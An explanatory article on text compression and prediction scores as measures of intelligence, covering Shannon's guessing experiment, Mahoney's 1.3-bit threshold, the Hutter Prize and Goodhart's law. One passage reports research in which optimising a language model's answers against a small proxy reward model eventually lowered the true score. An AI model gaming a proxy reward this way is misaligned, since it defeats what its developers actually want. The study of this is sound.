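# Compression and prediction scores as measures of intelligence, and how Goodhart's law affects them

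## How text prediction, compression and Goodhart's law work

Text compression means rewriting a text in fewer bits so that a program can later restore it exactly. A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Any program that predicts text can serve as the core of a compressor, and better predictions make the compressed file smaller. Some researchers have proposed the number of bits in the compressed file as a measure of intelligence, and in 1999 the computer scientist Matt Mahoney gave a specific figure for English text.

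A compression score is objective and easy to compute, and nobody has to write or mark an exam. It is also a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for a target, the property people care about. Goodhart's law is the maxim, from monetary economics, that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise it. Whether that happens to a compression score depends a good deal on what the score counts.

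### From predictions to a code

Claude Shannon's source coding theorem of 1948 ties the length of a code to probability. In an ideal code, a symbol to which the predictor gave probability p takes −log2 p bits: one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, about ten for one in a thousand. Probabilities multiply along a text and logarithms add, so the whole text takes

code length = −log2 p(x1) − log2 p(x2 | x1) − … − log2 p(xn | x1 … xn−1)

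where p(x2 | x1) is the probability of the second symbol given the first, and so on.

A toy language has only the letters a, p, r and t, and its consonants and vowels tend to alternate. Two predictors assign probabilities to each letter of the text "papa" in this language. The uniform predictor gives every letter 1/4 each time. The alternating predictor does the same for the first letter, but its later probabilities depend on the letter before. After a consonant, it gives 1/2 to a and 1/6 to each consonant. After an a, it gives 1/2 to p, 1/4 to r, and 1/8 each to t and a.

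| Letter | Uniform predictor | Alternating predictor | Interval under the alternating predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1/4, 2 bits | 1/4, 2 bits | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| a | 1/4, 2 bits | 1/2, 1 bit | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| p | 1/4, 2 bits | 1/2, 1 bit | 0.265625 to 0.328125 |
| a | 1/4, 2 bits | 1/2, 1 bit | 0.265625 to 0.296875 |
| Whole text | 1/256, 8 bits | 1/32, 5 bits | |

The alternating predictor saves three bits here, but it won't always save bits. On "paat", which breaks the pattern, it uses 2, 1, 3 and 3 bits, a total of nine, while the uniform predictor uses eight.

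The five bits are a sum of logarithms. Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, uses the same probabilities to produce an actual string of bits, and *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure for language models. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into one stretch per letter, in a fixed order (here alphabetical), each as wide as that letter's probability. It keeps the stretch for the letter that actually occurred, divides that stretch in proportion to the next set of probabilities, and repeats this until the text ends. The last column of the table shows the interval shrinking to a final width of 1/32. Any number inside this final interval identifies "papa". The six binary digits 010001 are enough, because every number between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins with them lies inside the interval. A receiver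 who has the same predictor and knows that the text is four letters long repeats the divisions and at each step picks the letter whose stretch contains the number.

The real code took six bits where the ideal was five. This overhead does not grow with the text. Delétang and colleagues put it at about a bit for exact arithmetic, plus a rounding cost that is negligible on ordinary 32- or 64-bit machines. For a book-length text, the size of the compressed file is therefore almost exactly the sum of the logarithms. Any compressor, even the everyday program gzip, can also be turned into a predictor by assigning a probability of 2 to the power −k to a continuation that makes the file k bits longer.

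A full measure of compressed size would also count the program that restores the text, as the Hutter Prize contest does. Scores for language models usually leave it out.

### Log loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Log loss, or cross-entropy, is the code length divided by the number of symbols. For "papa" it is 2 bits per letter under the uniform predictor and 1.25 under the alternating one. Perplexity is 2 raised to the log loss in bits, which gives 4 and about 2.4. A perplexity of 2.4 means that the predictor's uncertainty was on average equal to that of a choice among 2.4 equally likely letters. Most training software uses natural logarithms, so it gives the loss in nats; dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. Developers train language models to minimise this loss, so, as Delétang and colleagues observe, ordinary training is training for maximum compression.

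Most language models do not predict letters. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, often words or parts of words, and the model predicts one token at a time. Tokenizers differ between models, and a token that covers more text is harder to predict. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, an analysis of a public contest for small language models, give figures that show how much this matters. With a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, the average token covered about 2.4 bytes of the contest's text. With 8,192 tokens it covered about 3.7. (A byte is eight bits of storage, enough for one unaccented letter.) The contest's baseline model, which had the smaller vocabulary, needed 1.2244 bits per byte. Suppose a model with the larger vocabulary compressed the same text to exactly the same size:

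| | 1,024 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Bits per byte | 1.2244 | 1.2244 |
| Bits per token | 2.94 | 4.53 |
| Nats per token | 2.04 | 3.14 |
| Perplexity per token | 7.7 | 23 |

The two compressed files are equally long, and yet one perplexity is three times the other. Loss per token cannot rank these models. Bits per byte (BPB) can, because it divides the total by a quantity that belongs to the text:

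BPB = bits per token ÷ bytes per token

Bits per character (BPC) divides by the number of characters instead of bytes. The two measures are nearly equal for plain English. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes in the standard UTF-8 encoding, so 0.9 BPB on Chinese text is about 2.7 BPC.

Two models that give every text the same probability therefore get the same BPB, whatever their tokenizers. Many papers go further and describe BPB as independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) dispute this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. An untrained model gives every token in its vocabulary roughly the same probability, so its loss per token is about the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or 10 bits for 1,024 tokens and 13 bits for 8,192. The smaller vocabulary has the lower loss per token, but its tokens average 2.4 bytes against 3.7 for the larger one, so its BPB is higher,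 at about 4.2 against 3.5. Neither model has learned anything, so the difference comes from the tokenizers. A tokenizer's vocabulary is built from strings that are common in real text, so even a model that picks tokens at random gives ordinary text a higher probability than gibberish of the same length. On English web text, Schaeffer and Koyejo found that untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens.

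They also prove that no metric can have three desirable properties together: only the true distribution scores best, identical predictions get identical scores, and untrained models tie. BPB has the first two, which seem the right ones to keep for measuring compression, since the tokenizer is part of the compressor. But it is misleading to treat a BPB gap between two tokenizers as a gap in what the models learned.

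### What the score adds up

Even a perfect predictor cannot get to zero bits, because earlier text rarely settles what comes next. The average code length under the true probabilities is the entropy of the source, and no lossless code can do better on average. Any model's expected log loss splits into two parts:

expected log loss = entropy of the source + avoidable error

The avoidable error (in information theory, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Suppose that in some body of text a question gets the answer "yes" nine times in ten and "no" otherwise. The entropy is 0.469 bits per answer. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 averages 0.522 bits, of which 0.053 are avoidable. A model that gives it 0.5 averages 1 bit, of which 0.531 are avoidable. Overconfidence also increases the error. A model that gives "yes" a probability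 of 0.99 averages 0.677 bits, because each "no" takes 6.6 bits.

Nobody knows the exact entropy of real text, so it is impossible to tell from a score of 1.0 BPB how much lower a better model could score. Differences between models' scores on the same text are still meaningful, because the entropy is the same for every model and cancels out. But the proportion of avoidable error that an improvement removes depends on the entropy. A fall from 1.0 to 0.9 BPB removes half of the avoidable error if the entropy is 0.8, but only an eighth if it is 0.2. Scores on different texts are even harder to compare, because one text may be more predictable than the other.

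Log loss adds up the bits needed to encode a text, so a bit saved on a comma counts as much as a bit saved on a date. Suppose a model compresses a 3,000-byte encyclopedia page to 3,000 bits. If further training teaches it the page's line-break conventions and saves half a bit on each of 40 lines, the total falls by 20 bits. If training instead raises the probability of "Canberra" as the capital of Australia from 1/16 to 1/2, the total falls by 3 bits, though only this improvement would raise the model's score on a quiz. A related problem is that frequent strings can dominate perplexity and bits per byte and hide subtler differences on the rest of the text. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models fit text, includes an extra metric for this reason.

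Schaeffer and Koyejo make the point precise for multiple-choice questions by splitting the bits that a model needs for the correct answer into a format term (the bits needed to answer with any of the options), a decision term (the bits needed to choose the correct option among them) and a rendering term (the bits needed for its particular wording). Accuracy depends only on how the model divides probability among the options, which the decision term measures. They then tested 49 released models from two collections, each of which included different tokenizers, on four benchmarks, scoring answers once by the option's letter and once by its text. In all sixteen combinations of collection, benchmark and scoring method, the format term accounted for more of the BPB difference between tokenizers than the decision term did.

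That finding is limited because the models within each collection had similar training and all scored at chance on option letters, so there may have been little difference in ability for BPB to measure. It does show that BPB can change a lot for reasons unrelated to choosing right answers.

Such a sum is linked to intelligence because agents need predictions to choose actions that achieve their goals. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A doctor who can forecast how a patient will respond to each of two drugs will, other things equal, choose the better drug more often. People write about almost everything, so a program that predicts all kinds of text well would seem to need knowledge of almost everything.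 Good prediction is useful to an intelligent agent but not sufficient, because the agent must also search among possible actions, and the predictions that matter to its choice may account for a tiny share of the bits.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, formulated the law in a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy. Monetary authorities had looked for a measure of the money supply that moved with incomes or inflation, so that they could use it to guide policy. According to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, whichever measure they chose soon lost that relationship because bankers changed their behaviour in response. Goodhart originally wrote that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Keith Hoskin and the anthropologist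 Marilyn Strathern later produced the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Either wording of Goodhart's law covers several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. Suppose a laboratory trains a hundred models, measures the BPB of each on a small sample of held-out text (text that it kept out of training), and picks the best. The winner is probably good, and probably also lucky in the sample. In the simplest model the proxy equals the target plus independent noise. If both follow normal distributions, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected target for a proxy score of m is

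E[target | proxy = m] = E[target] + (m − E[target] − E[noise]) × Var(target) ÷ (Var(target) + Var(noise))

In a simple example, higher scores mean better models, and the target and noise both have mean zero and the same variance. The target then accounts for 1/2 of the proxy's variance, so a proxy score of 4 implies an expected target of 2. If a larger sample cuts the noise variance to a third of the target's, that share rises to 3/4 and the same score implies an expected target of 3.

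In this case, the model with the best proxy score is still the best choice, but the laboratory overestimates it. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the earlier post in which Garrabrant introduced the four variants, gives the usual way to correct the overestimate, which is to choose with one proxy and then estimate the result with a second one whose errors are independent. Testing the winning model on a fresh sample does this. However, the top scorer remains the best choice only if the noise is well behaved. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and target, that is, how often very large errors occur. Depending on that tail, further optimisation may be useless for the target (the paper calls this the weak form of the law) or harmful to it (the strong form).

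Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose that, among models scoring between 1.5 and 0.9 BPB on some collection of web pages, lower scores go with better answers to questions, because models save bits by learning grammar and widely known facts. Below 0.9, the remaining savings might come mostly from predicting user names, serial numbers and page layout. BPB would keep falling while the answers stayed the same, or got worse if the model had to give up capacity to predict these details. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The relationship that people learned from ordinary cases may have been a simplification whose errors appear only at more extreme values, or the relationship itself may change at some point.

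Gao and colleagues measured such a reversal in a different setting. They trained small reward models, which score a language model's answers, to imitate the judgments of a larger "gold" reward model, then optimised answers against the small models. With further optimisation, the gold score first rose and then fell. In their normal-noise model, regressional Goodhart could slow the rise but not reverse it, and they attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Because the gold model stood in for human judges, the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but leaves open how large the effect would be with people.

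Causal Goodhart arises when a proxy and a target are correlated for some reason other than the proxy producing the target, and someone acts directly on the proxy. For example, more and better training tends to both lower a model's BPB and improve its answers. An engineer might notice this correlation and attach a table of common phrases and their usual continuations. The table lowers BPB because common phrases now take fewer bits to encode, but it does so without the training that improves answers. *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes this variant from the other three by noting that it disappears if one only selects among existing models by their scores, without intervening to change the scores. So a correlation across models built for other purposes can be real and still be a poor guide to what will happen when people start changing models to lower their BPB.

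Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals, such as a contestant who wants the prize when the contest organiser wants capable models. If the contestant obtains the test text and trains a model on it, the model can reproduce the text nearly word for word, and its BPB on that text drops towards zero without any gain elsewhere. The presence of test material in training data is called contamination, and it often happens by accident, when a developer collects web pages that include the test. Accidental contamination distorts the score just as much, but a contestant who does it on purpose will also try to hide it. Manheim and Garrabrant add that such a party can use any of the other mechanisms too. For example, a contestant deliberately uses regressional Goodhart by training the same model five hundred times with different random starting values and submitting only the run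 with the lowest BPB.

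## Mahoney's 1999 proposal: 1.3 bits per character as the mark of intelligence

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed an imitation game as a test of machine intelligence. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. The Loebner competition ran a version of the game every year in the 1990s, and entrants used tricks to fool the judges. Some programs steered the conversation towards a prepared life story, and one posed as a paranoid schizophrenic so that incoherent replies would seem in character. Such tricks are an example of adversarial Goodhart. Partly because of them, Mahoney's 1999 paper *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* proposed replacing the game with a compression ratio. The game was also expensive, and its outcome depended on the judge.

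In Mahoney's test, the tester uses the machine's language model to compress ordinary English, without a judge. A machine that needs 1.3 bits per character or fewer counts as having artificial intelligence. The threshold comes from experiments in which people guessed the next letter of a text, so the test in effect measures whether a machine predicts English as well as a person does.

### The argument from three distributions

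Mahoney's main argument is that compression is a stricter test than Turing's. It compares three probability distributions over replies to the judge's questions: L for the human contestant, M for the machine and J for the judge. The judge has two sets of replies and knows that one is human, but has only J as a guide to what a person would say. The odds that the machine's replies m are the human ones, rather than the person's replies c, are then J(m) ÷ J(c). Averaging the logarithm of these odds over many games gives

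expected log odds in the machine's favour = H_J(L) − H_J(M)

Here H_J(P) is the judge's cross-entropy, in bits per reply, on replies drawn from P. The machine passes if the result is zero or more, which means the judge finds the machine's replies no more surprising than the person's.

A machine with M = L scores exactly zero and passes. L is also the only distribution that compresses human text optimally, so an ideal compressor could play the game by drawing each reply from its own probabilities.

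The converse does not hold. In the earlier example, people answer "yes" nine times in ten. If the judge knows these odds, human replies average 0.469 bits under the judge's model, which is the full entropy, while the replies of a machine that always says "yes" average 0.152 bits. The machine therefore scores 0.317 bits better than people do. Yet it is useless as a compressor, because it gives "no" a probability of zero and so has no code for the answer that one person in ten gives.

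This example works only if the judge knows nothing about machines. Mahoney assumes this because he thinks a fair test allows no contact beforehand. But he also observes that Loebner judges could have looked for typing errors, which most of the machines never made. A judge who knew that machines give suspiciously typical answers would, after enough questions, catch the one that always says "yes". So compression may not be the harder test when the judge is experienced. The part of the argument Mahoney needs most still holds, because a machine with M = L gives the judge nothing to detect.

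Mahoney adds two pieces of evidence. The first is that predicting text draws on several kinds of knowledge. To complete "roses are r_", people use the knowledge that a vowel usually follows an r, that an adjective is likely after "are", that roses have colours, and that they are red. Mahoney also damaged a Thomas Hardy novel by swapping letters within words, whole words, or phrases, and found that the better compressors made more use of syntax and meaning. The second is that nobody had solved the problem. On three books reduced to lower-case letters and spaces, the best program, boa, averaged 1.87 bits per character.

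One objection is that people cannot compress text. Mahoney replies that people can predict text, but that decompression requires an exact copy of the predictor used for compression, and nobody can copy a brain.

### Shannon's guessing experiment

The human figure goes back to Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, in which he used people as predictors. The text used only 27 different symbols, the letters and the space. The subject guessed each symbol until they got it right, and the experimenter recorded the number of guesses. In one passage, the first guess was right for 79 of the 102 symbols.

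Shannon's idea was that the list of guess numbers contains the same information as the text. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the text from the numbers alone. If q_i is the share of symbols that the subject gets on guess number i, the entropy lies between two bounds:

Σ i (q_i − q_(i+1)) log2 i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ q_i log2 q_i

The experiment gives a range because different symbol probabilities can produce the same guess counts. Suppose a subject gets 80% of the symbols on the first guess and the other 20% on the second. If every symbol is a choice between one candidate with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, the entropy is 0.722 bits per symbol, the upper bound. The guess counts would be the same if 60% of the symbols were certain and the other 40% were each a choice between two equally likely candidates, because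 the subject would get the certain ones and half of the others on the first guess. The entropy would then be only 0.4 bits per symbol, the lower bound.

Shannon's main experiment used a hundred passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the subject knew the 14 preceding letters, the bounds were 1.2 and 2.1 bits per letter. In a similar test with 100 letters known, the subject's first guess was right 80 times in 100, and the bounds fell to 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, the higher of which is Mahoney's threshold.

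The 1.3 figure rests on little data. Shannon saw "considerable sampling error" in his figures, and had proved the lower bound only for an ideal predictor. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) infers from his acknowledgements that the subjects were his wife and a collaborator. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King asked people to bet on the next letter, which reveals their probabilities directly. They also arrived at an upper bound of 1.3, but according to Mahoney they could measure only one sentence.

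In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney tried to narrow the range by having a compression program play Shannon's game. The program's true entropy could be calculated from the compressed size, so he could see where it fell between the game's bounds. On the full Hardy novel, the bounds were 1.42 and 2.45 bits per character and the true value was 2.06, about 63% of the way from the lower bound to the upper. The same proportion of Shannon's range gives about 1.04 bits. This is a rough guide at best, because the proportion was 91% on a short extract and fell as the text grew. Mahoney still settled on an estimate of about 1 bit per character.

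### What the argument proves

If the entropy of English is about 1 bit per character, a machine at the 1.3-bit threshold uses 0.3 bits more than the ideal on every character, or 30 bits more on a reply of 100 characters. The true distribution would then typically give a human reply about a billion times the probability that the machine gives it. The proof covers only M = L, so it doesn't apply to such a machine. The extra 0.3 bits might come mostly from poor prediction of spelling and punctuation, or mostly from poor prediction of meaning.

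The proof also does not show which of two imperfect compressors is more intelligent. The text in Mahoney's test includes both questions and answers, but a player of the imitation game only has to produce answers. Suppose compressor A uses 40 bits on a typical question and 10 on its answer, while compressor B uses 30 and 15. B compresses the dialogue better, at 45 bits against 50, but A gives the human answer 32 times as much probability. Even if the ideal compressor would pass, concluding that the better compressor is more intelligent requires the further claim that saving bits anywhere in the text goes with better answers. This is an empirical claim that does not follow from the three distributions.

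When Mahoney set up a public ranking of compressors in 2006, he conceded in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that it was "not known" whether the benchmark would lead to AI. He also wrote that building a good language model is a different task from building one that is useful for a particular purpose.

### Programs that passed the threshold

The test file for that ranking, enwik9, is the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. At 1.3 bits per byte, it would take up 162.5 MB. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, last updated in March 2026, lists 31 programs below that size, and the contest records are far lower. One of them is ppmonstr J, a conventional program that nobody would expect to hold a conversation. Its result is 157,049,402 bytes with the decompressor included, or 1.26 bits per byte. It predicts each character by counting what followed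 the same few characters earlier in the file, and Mahoney ran it with a maximum of 16 characters of context.

However, the comparison with Shannon's subjects is loose. They read plain prose in 27 symbols, while enwik9 contains capitals, punctuation, tables, links, user names and timestamps. Some of this is hard to predict. Mahoney estimates that capitals and punctuation add about 0.25 bits per character. Other parts are very easy to predict. In *Analysis of dataset in the large text compression benchmark*, Mahoney (2006) found a stretch of about 150 MB that compressed nearly three times as well as the text around it. It held thousands of articles on American towns, apparently generated from census tables.

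In *About the Test Data*, Mahoney (2006) made the comparison closer by reducing the file to readable text in Shannon's alphabet, with numbers spelled out, and compressing it again.

| Program | Text | Bits per character or byte |
|---|---|---|
| boa | Three books, 27 symbols | 1.87 |
| boa | enwik9 | 1.71 |
| ppmonstr J | enwik9 | 1.26 |
| ppmonstr J | enwik9 cut to 27 symbols | 1.31 |
| paq8h | enwik9 | 1.18 |
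| paq8h | enwik9 cut to 27 symbols | 1.22 |

On the cleaned text, ppmonstr J just misses the threshold, though it had less memory in that test, and paq8h, the leading program of mid-2006, still passes. Scores also depend on the file. In the table, boa, the best program in the 1999 paper, improves from 1.87 to 1.71 without any change to its code. These programs learn as they go, so a longer file gives them more to learn from, and enwik9 is also a different kind of text. Mahoney admitted that nobody had measured how well people predict enwik9, so the human score on this file could be above or below 1.3.

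Even so, the threshold is hard to defend, because a program with no apparent grasp of meaning came close to the human figure by counting short strings in a very large file. Mahoney had expected that programs would need knowledge of the world to reach that figure.

Shannon's figure also depends on how much text the predictor has already seen. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) replayed the game with four language models. On web text, the models' code lengths were within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context, but they kept falling slowly, without levelling off, as context grew to about 10,000 characters. A machine with a whole chapter in memory has an easier task than a person who has seen two lines, so 1.3 bits is not a fixed human level to compare with any machine's score.

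### People against language models

A direct comparison requires people and machines to predict the same text. For some years, a widely quoted estimate of human perplexity was about 12 per word, against 20.5 for OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found that the human estimate was extrapolated from ratings of how human various sentences seemed, and they rejected it. They then ran two experiments on ordinary web pages.

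In the first, 60 people made 18,530 guesses at the most likely next token in random passages. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3 on the same dataset. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model by 2022 standards, beat every participant. Practice made little difference. Seven people who made more than 500 guesses each scored between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliar tokens may explain part of the gap, which shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens.

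Log loss is calculated from probabilities, and no person can assign them to 50,000 possible tokens. So in the second experiment, 54 people saw a passage and two candidate tokens, the real one and one generated by the language model GPT-2 small. They rated how likely a given candidate was to be the real one, choosing from eleven probabilities between 1% and 99%. Shlegeris and colleagues used the resulting ratios to estimate the probability people would have given the real token. The estimated human perplexity was worse than that of GPT-2 small. This estimate is much less reliable than the 29%, because some participants found the scoring confusing and people are poor at stating calibrated probabilities.

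These models met Mahoney's criterion for artificial intelligence. Yet people still wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 and did better on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a coherent writer needs to find only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor must assign the right probability to all of them and predict features of the text that no reader would notice. Prediction can also require more facts than one person can remember.

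This finding undermines Mahoney's 1999 premise that people must implicitly know the distribution of human text because their own speech and writing follow it. The text of the web comes from millions of writers, and a single reader predicts it badly. Shannon's game therefore measures how well a reader predicts text, but the proof requires a machine to match the distribution of the text itself, which is much harder.

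Later comparisons mostly agree, though the quality varies. *Predictive Language Processing in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) compared GPT-4 with earlier human results on sentences whose last few words were missing:

| How predictable the missing word was | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 91.1% | 96.8% |
| Medium | 20.3% | 44.3% |
| Low | 1% | 25.8% |

The low row deserves little weight because its sentences were grouped there after people had failed on them, so almost any other predictor would look good by comparison. The scoring also accepted any answer that appeared anywhere in the full sentence, which would include a word repeated from the visible part. Quach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding EEG Signals to Examine Human-Like Next-Word Prediction Behaviour in Language Models*, report instead that advanced models are close to human accuracy at predicting the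 next word. The size of the machines' lead seems to depend on the task, and people compare better with models when predicting whole words than when predicting tokens.

*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives better evidence on where the models' lead comes from. It reviews studies that use models' predictions to explain how long people spend reading each word. At first, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better, but from about 2022 further gains in prediction went with a worse fit to human readers. Oh and Linzen attribute the change to models' better memory. A model is likely to have retained that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, and it can repeat a passage from many pages back, while a human reader would have forgotten both. Part of the difference in bits between a strong model and a person therefore measures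 memory, which a test of intelligence should presumably count separately.

### Is compression the same thing as intelligence?

The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* describes the contest as "reducing the slippery concept of intelligence to hard file size numbers". The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* says that a program that compresses enwik9 better than a human should also be smarter than a human, and that most people would agree that this is artificial general intelligence.

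*Compression Presupposes Its Object*, an essay that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected as AI-assisted, makes the philosophical objection that a compressed file contains nothing the original did not already entail, whereas solving a problem adds something. For example, when two women claimed the same child, their testimony was symmetrical, so no shorter version of it would have identified the mother. Solomon obtained new evidence by threatening to cut the child in two.

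A defender can answer that the objection is about the file and leaves out the predictor. The program has to assign probabilities before it sees the next symbol, so it saves bits only if what it has learned applies to data it has not seen. Suppose a text reads "The train left at 3:40 and took 25 minutes, so it arrived at". A program that can add will give 4:05 a high probability even if that sentence has never occurred before, and in doing so it solves a small problem whose solution was not in the preceding text. The essay's comparison is also uneven, because it treats the compressor as fixed, with output that depends only on the input, but lets the problem solver contribute ideas of its own. A compressor's model contributes something in the same way.

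This reply seems right, but it doesn't show that prediction and intelligence are identical. A compressor that gives the correct answer a probability of 1/4 needs two bits to encode it, and the decompressed text is still perfect because those bits identify the answer. Someone who has to act on the answer gets no such correction. Solomon also had to find the threat among all possible actions, which prediction alone does not do. The essay points out that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, has a planning component for this, separate from the component that predicts by favouring short programs. A defender can drop the claim of identity and still use the score, since a measure only has to track ability, and experiments can test whether it does.

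## The Hutter Prize: twenty years of compressing one Wikipedia file

In 2006 Marcus Hutter set up a prize for compressing an extract from the English Wikipedia, because he believed that better compressors would have to be more intelligent. The entries show what programmers do when they are paid to improve a compression score, though Hutter did not design the contest as an experiment.

The first version used the 100 MB file enwik8 and a fund of €50,000. In 2020 Hutter made both ten times larger, so the contest now uses enwik9, the same billion-byte file as Mahoney's benchmark. Under the Hutter Prize rules, an entry of total size S that beats the previous record L earns

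award = €500,000 × (L − S) ÷ L

provided that the improvement is at least 1%. The fund does not shrink after an award. The eight awards in the Hutter Prize record tables add up to €37,895.

Compression and decompression must each finish within 70,000/T hours, where T is the machine's score on Geekbench 5, a standard speed test. This is about 49 hours on one of the organisers' laptops. A program may use up to 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk. It may not use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used to train most large AI models, or read outside data such as a dictionary file or a website.

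### From compression to action

In the Hutter Prize's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, Hutter links compression to prediction, and prediction to action. Someone who sees no pattern in a 1,000-digit sequence beginning 14159 can neither compress it nor guess the next digit. If they recognise it as the decimals of π, they can replace it with a short program that also gives digit 1,001.

Most data are only partly predictable. The counterpart of the short program is then a model M that gives the data X a probability, and the data take

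total size = size of M + log2 (1 ÷ P(X | M))

Hutter claims that the model with the smallest total also gives the best predictions of future data, and that an agent can use these predictions to choose its actions. He regards this combination of prediction and planning as a theoretical foundation for superintelligence.

Hutter chose Wikipedia as a broad sample of human knowledge, and estimates that enwik9 holds about as much non-visual knowledge as an average adult. To show why compressing it takes understanding, he gives the example of a sentence that states how many types of reference there are and then lists two. If the number is missing, a program that only matches strings has little basis for predicting it, while a program that can count gives "two" a high probability and saves bits. But the current record archive is about 880 million bits, and that "two" accounts for only a handful of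 them, so a 1% improvement may have little to do with counting.

### Why the program counts towards the total

The Hutter Prize rules add the size of the decompressor to the size of the archive. If only the archive counted, an entrant could submit a 1 GB program that prints enwik9 from an empty archive, and the compressed size would be zero. Counting both means that memorising gains nothing, because moving data from the archive into the program doesn't reduce the total. The program has to count at exactly its full size. If it counted at half, an entrant could put an entire 110 MB archive inside the program and add only 55 MB to the total.

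The compressor's size counts toward the score, along with the decompressor's. Otherwise an entrant could use a year of supercomputer time to make an archive, then submit a fake compressor that ignores its input and outputs the finished archive.

Machine-learning researchers usually guard against memorising by testing on held-out text. Hutter chose not to, because public text is full of copies, a secret test file can leak, and a network trained on the whole internet has probably seen any public test already. He scores entries by description length, which includes the size of the program, so every entrant can have the test file. Any of the file's text stored in the program counts towards that length.

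Compressors can use neural networks under this rule without including the trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which can take up more space than enwik9 itself. The method is called online training, or prequential coding. The compressor starts with an untrained network. It predicts the first piece of text, encodes the piece using the predicted probabilities, trains the network on it, and moves on to the next. The decompressor starts with the same untrained network, decodes the first piece, and trains on it in the same way, so it has the same probabilities for the second.

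A text of ten answers, nine "yes" and one "no", illustrates the saving. A model trained beforehand gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and needs 4.69 bits to encode the answers. Another 3.46 bits are needed to record which of the eleven possible counts of "yes" the model was trained on, for a total of 8.15. An online model starts at 1/2, and after n answers, k of them "yes", it gives "yes" a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the "no" comes last, the nine "yes" answers get probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and so on up to 9/10, and the "no" gets 1/11. Their product is 1/110, which takes 6.78 bits to encode, and the position of the "no" doesn't change it. The online model needs fewer bits in total, even though it predicts badly at first, because it has no parameters to send.

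Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026) applies the method to a 163-million-weight Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. At two bytes each, those weights would take up 326 MB, about three times the size of the finished archive. The program instead includes a 4.33 MB starting point and learns the rest from the file. Its total for enwik9 is 105,388,353 bytes.

A network that does not learn from the file compresses it much less effectively at this length. *ts_zip*, by the programmer Fabrice Bellard, uses a language model with 169 million weights that others had already trained, while the conventional program cmix learns from the file as it compresses it.

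| Program | enwik8, bits per byte | enwik9, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ts_zip, model not counted | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| cmix v21, decompressor not counted | 1.17 | 0.86 |

The pretrained model wins on the short file, where cmix has had little time to learn, and loses clearly on the long one.

### What the winners changed

The baseline for enwik9 was phda9, and four programs have won money since.

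| Program | Date | Total bytes | Improvement | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phda9 | July 2019 | 116,673,681 | | 23 h | 6.3 GB |
| starlit | May 2021 | 115,352,938 | 1.1% | 50 h | 10 GB |
| fast-cmix | July 2023 | 114,156,155 | 1.0% | 43 h | 8.4 GB |
| fx-cmix | February 2024 | 112,578,322 | 1.4% | 50 h | 8.9 GB |
| fx2-cmix | September 2024 | 110,793,128 | 1.6% | 48 h | 9.8 GB |

The total fell by 5.0% in a little over five years, from 0.93 to 0.89 bits per byte. In June 2026 the prize page listed no winner after fx2-cmix, but *Semi-automated Judging Assistant* (Bowery, 2026) reported a "30x increase" in the rate of entries. It announced a tool for checking them, partly to handle the increase and partly to protect the judges' computers from hostile programs.

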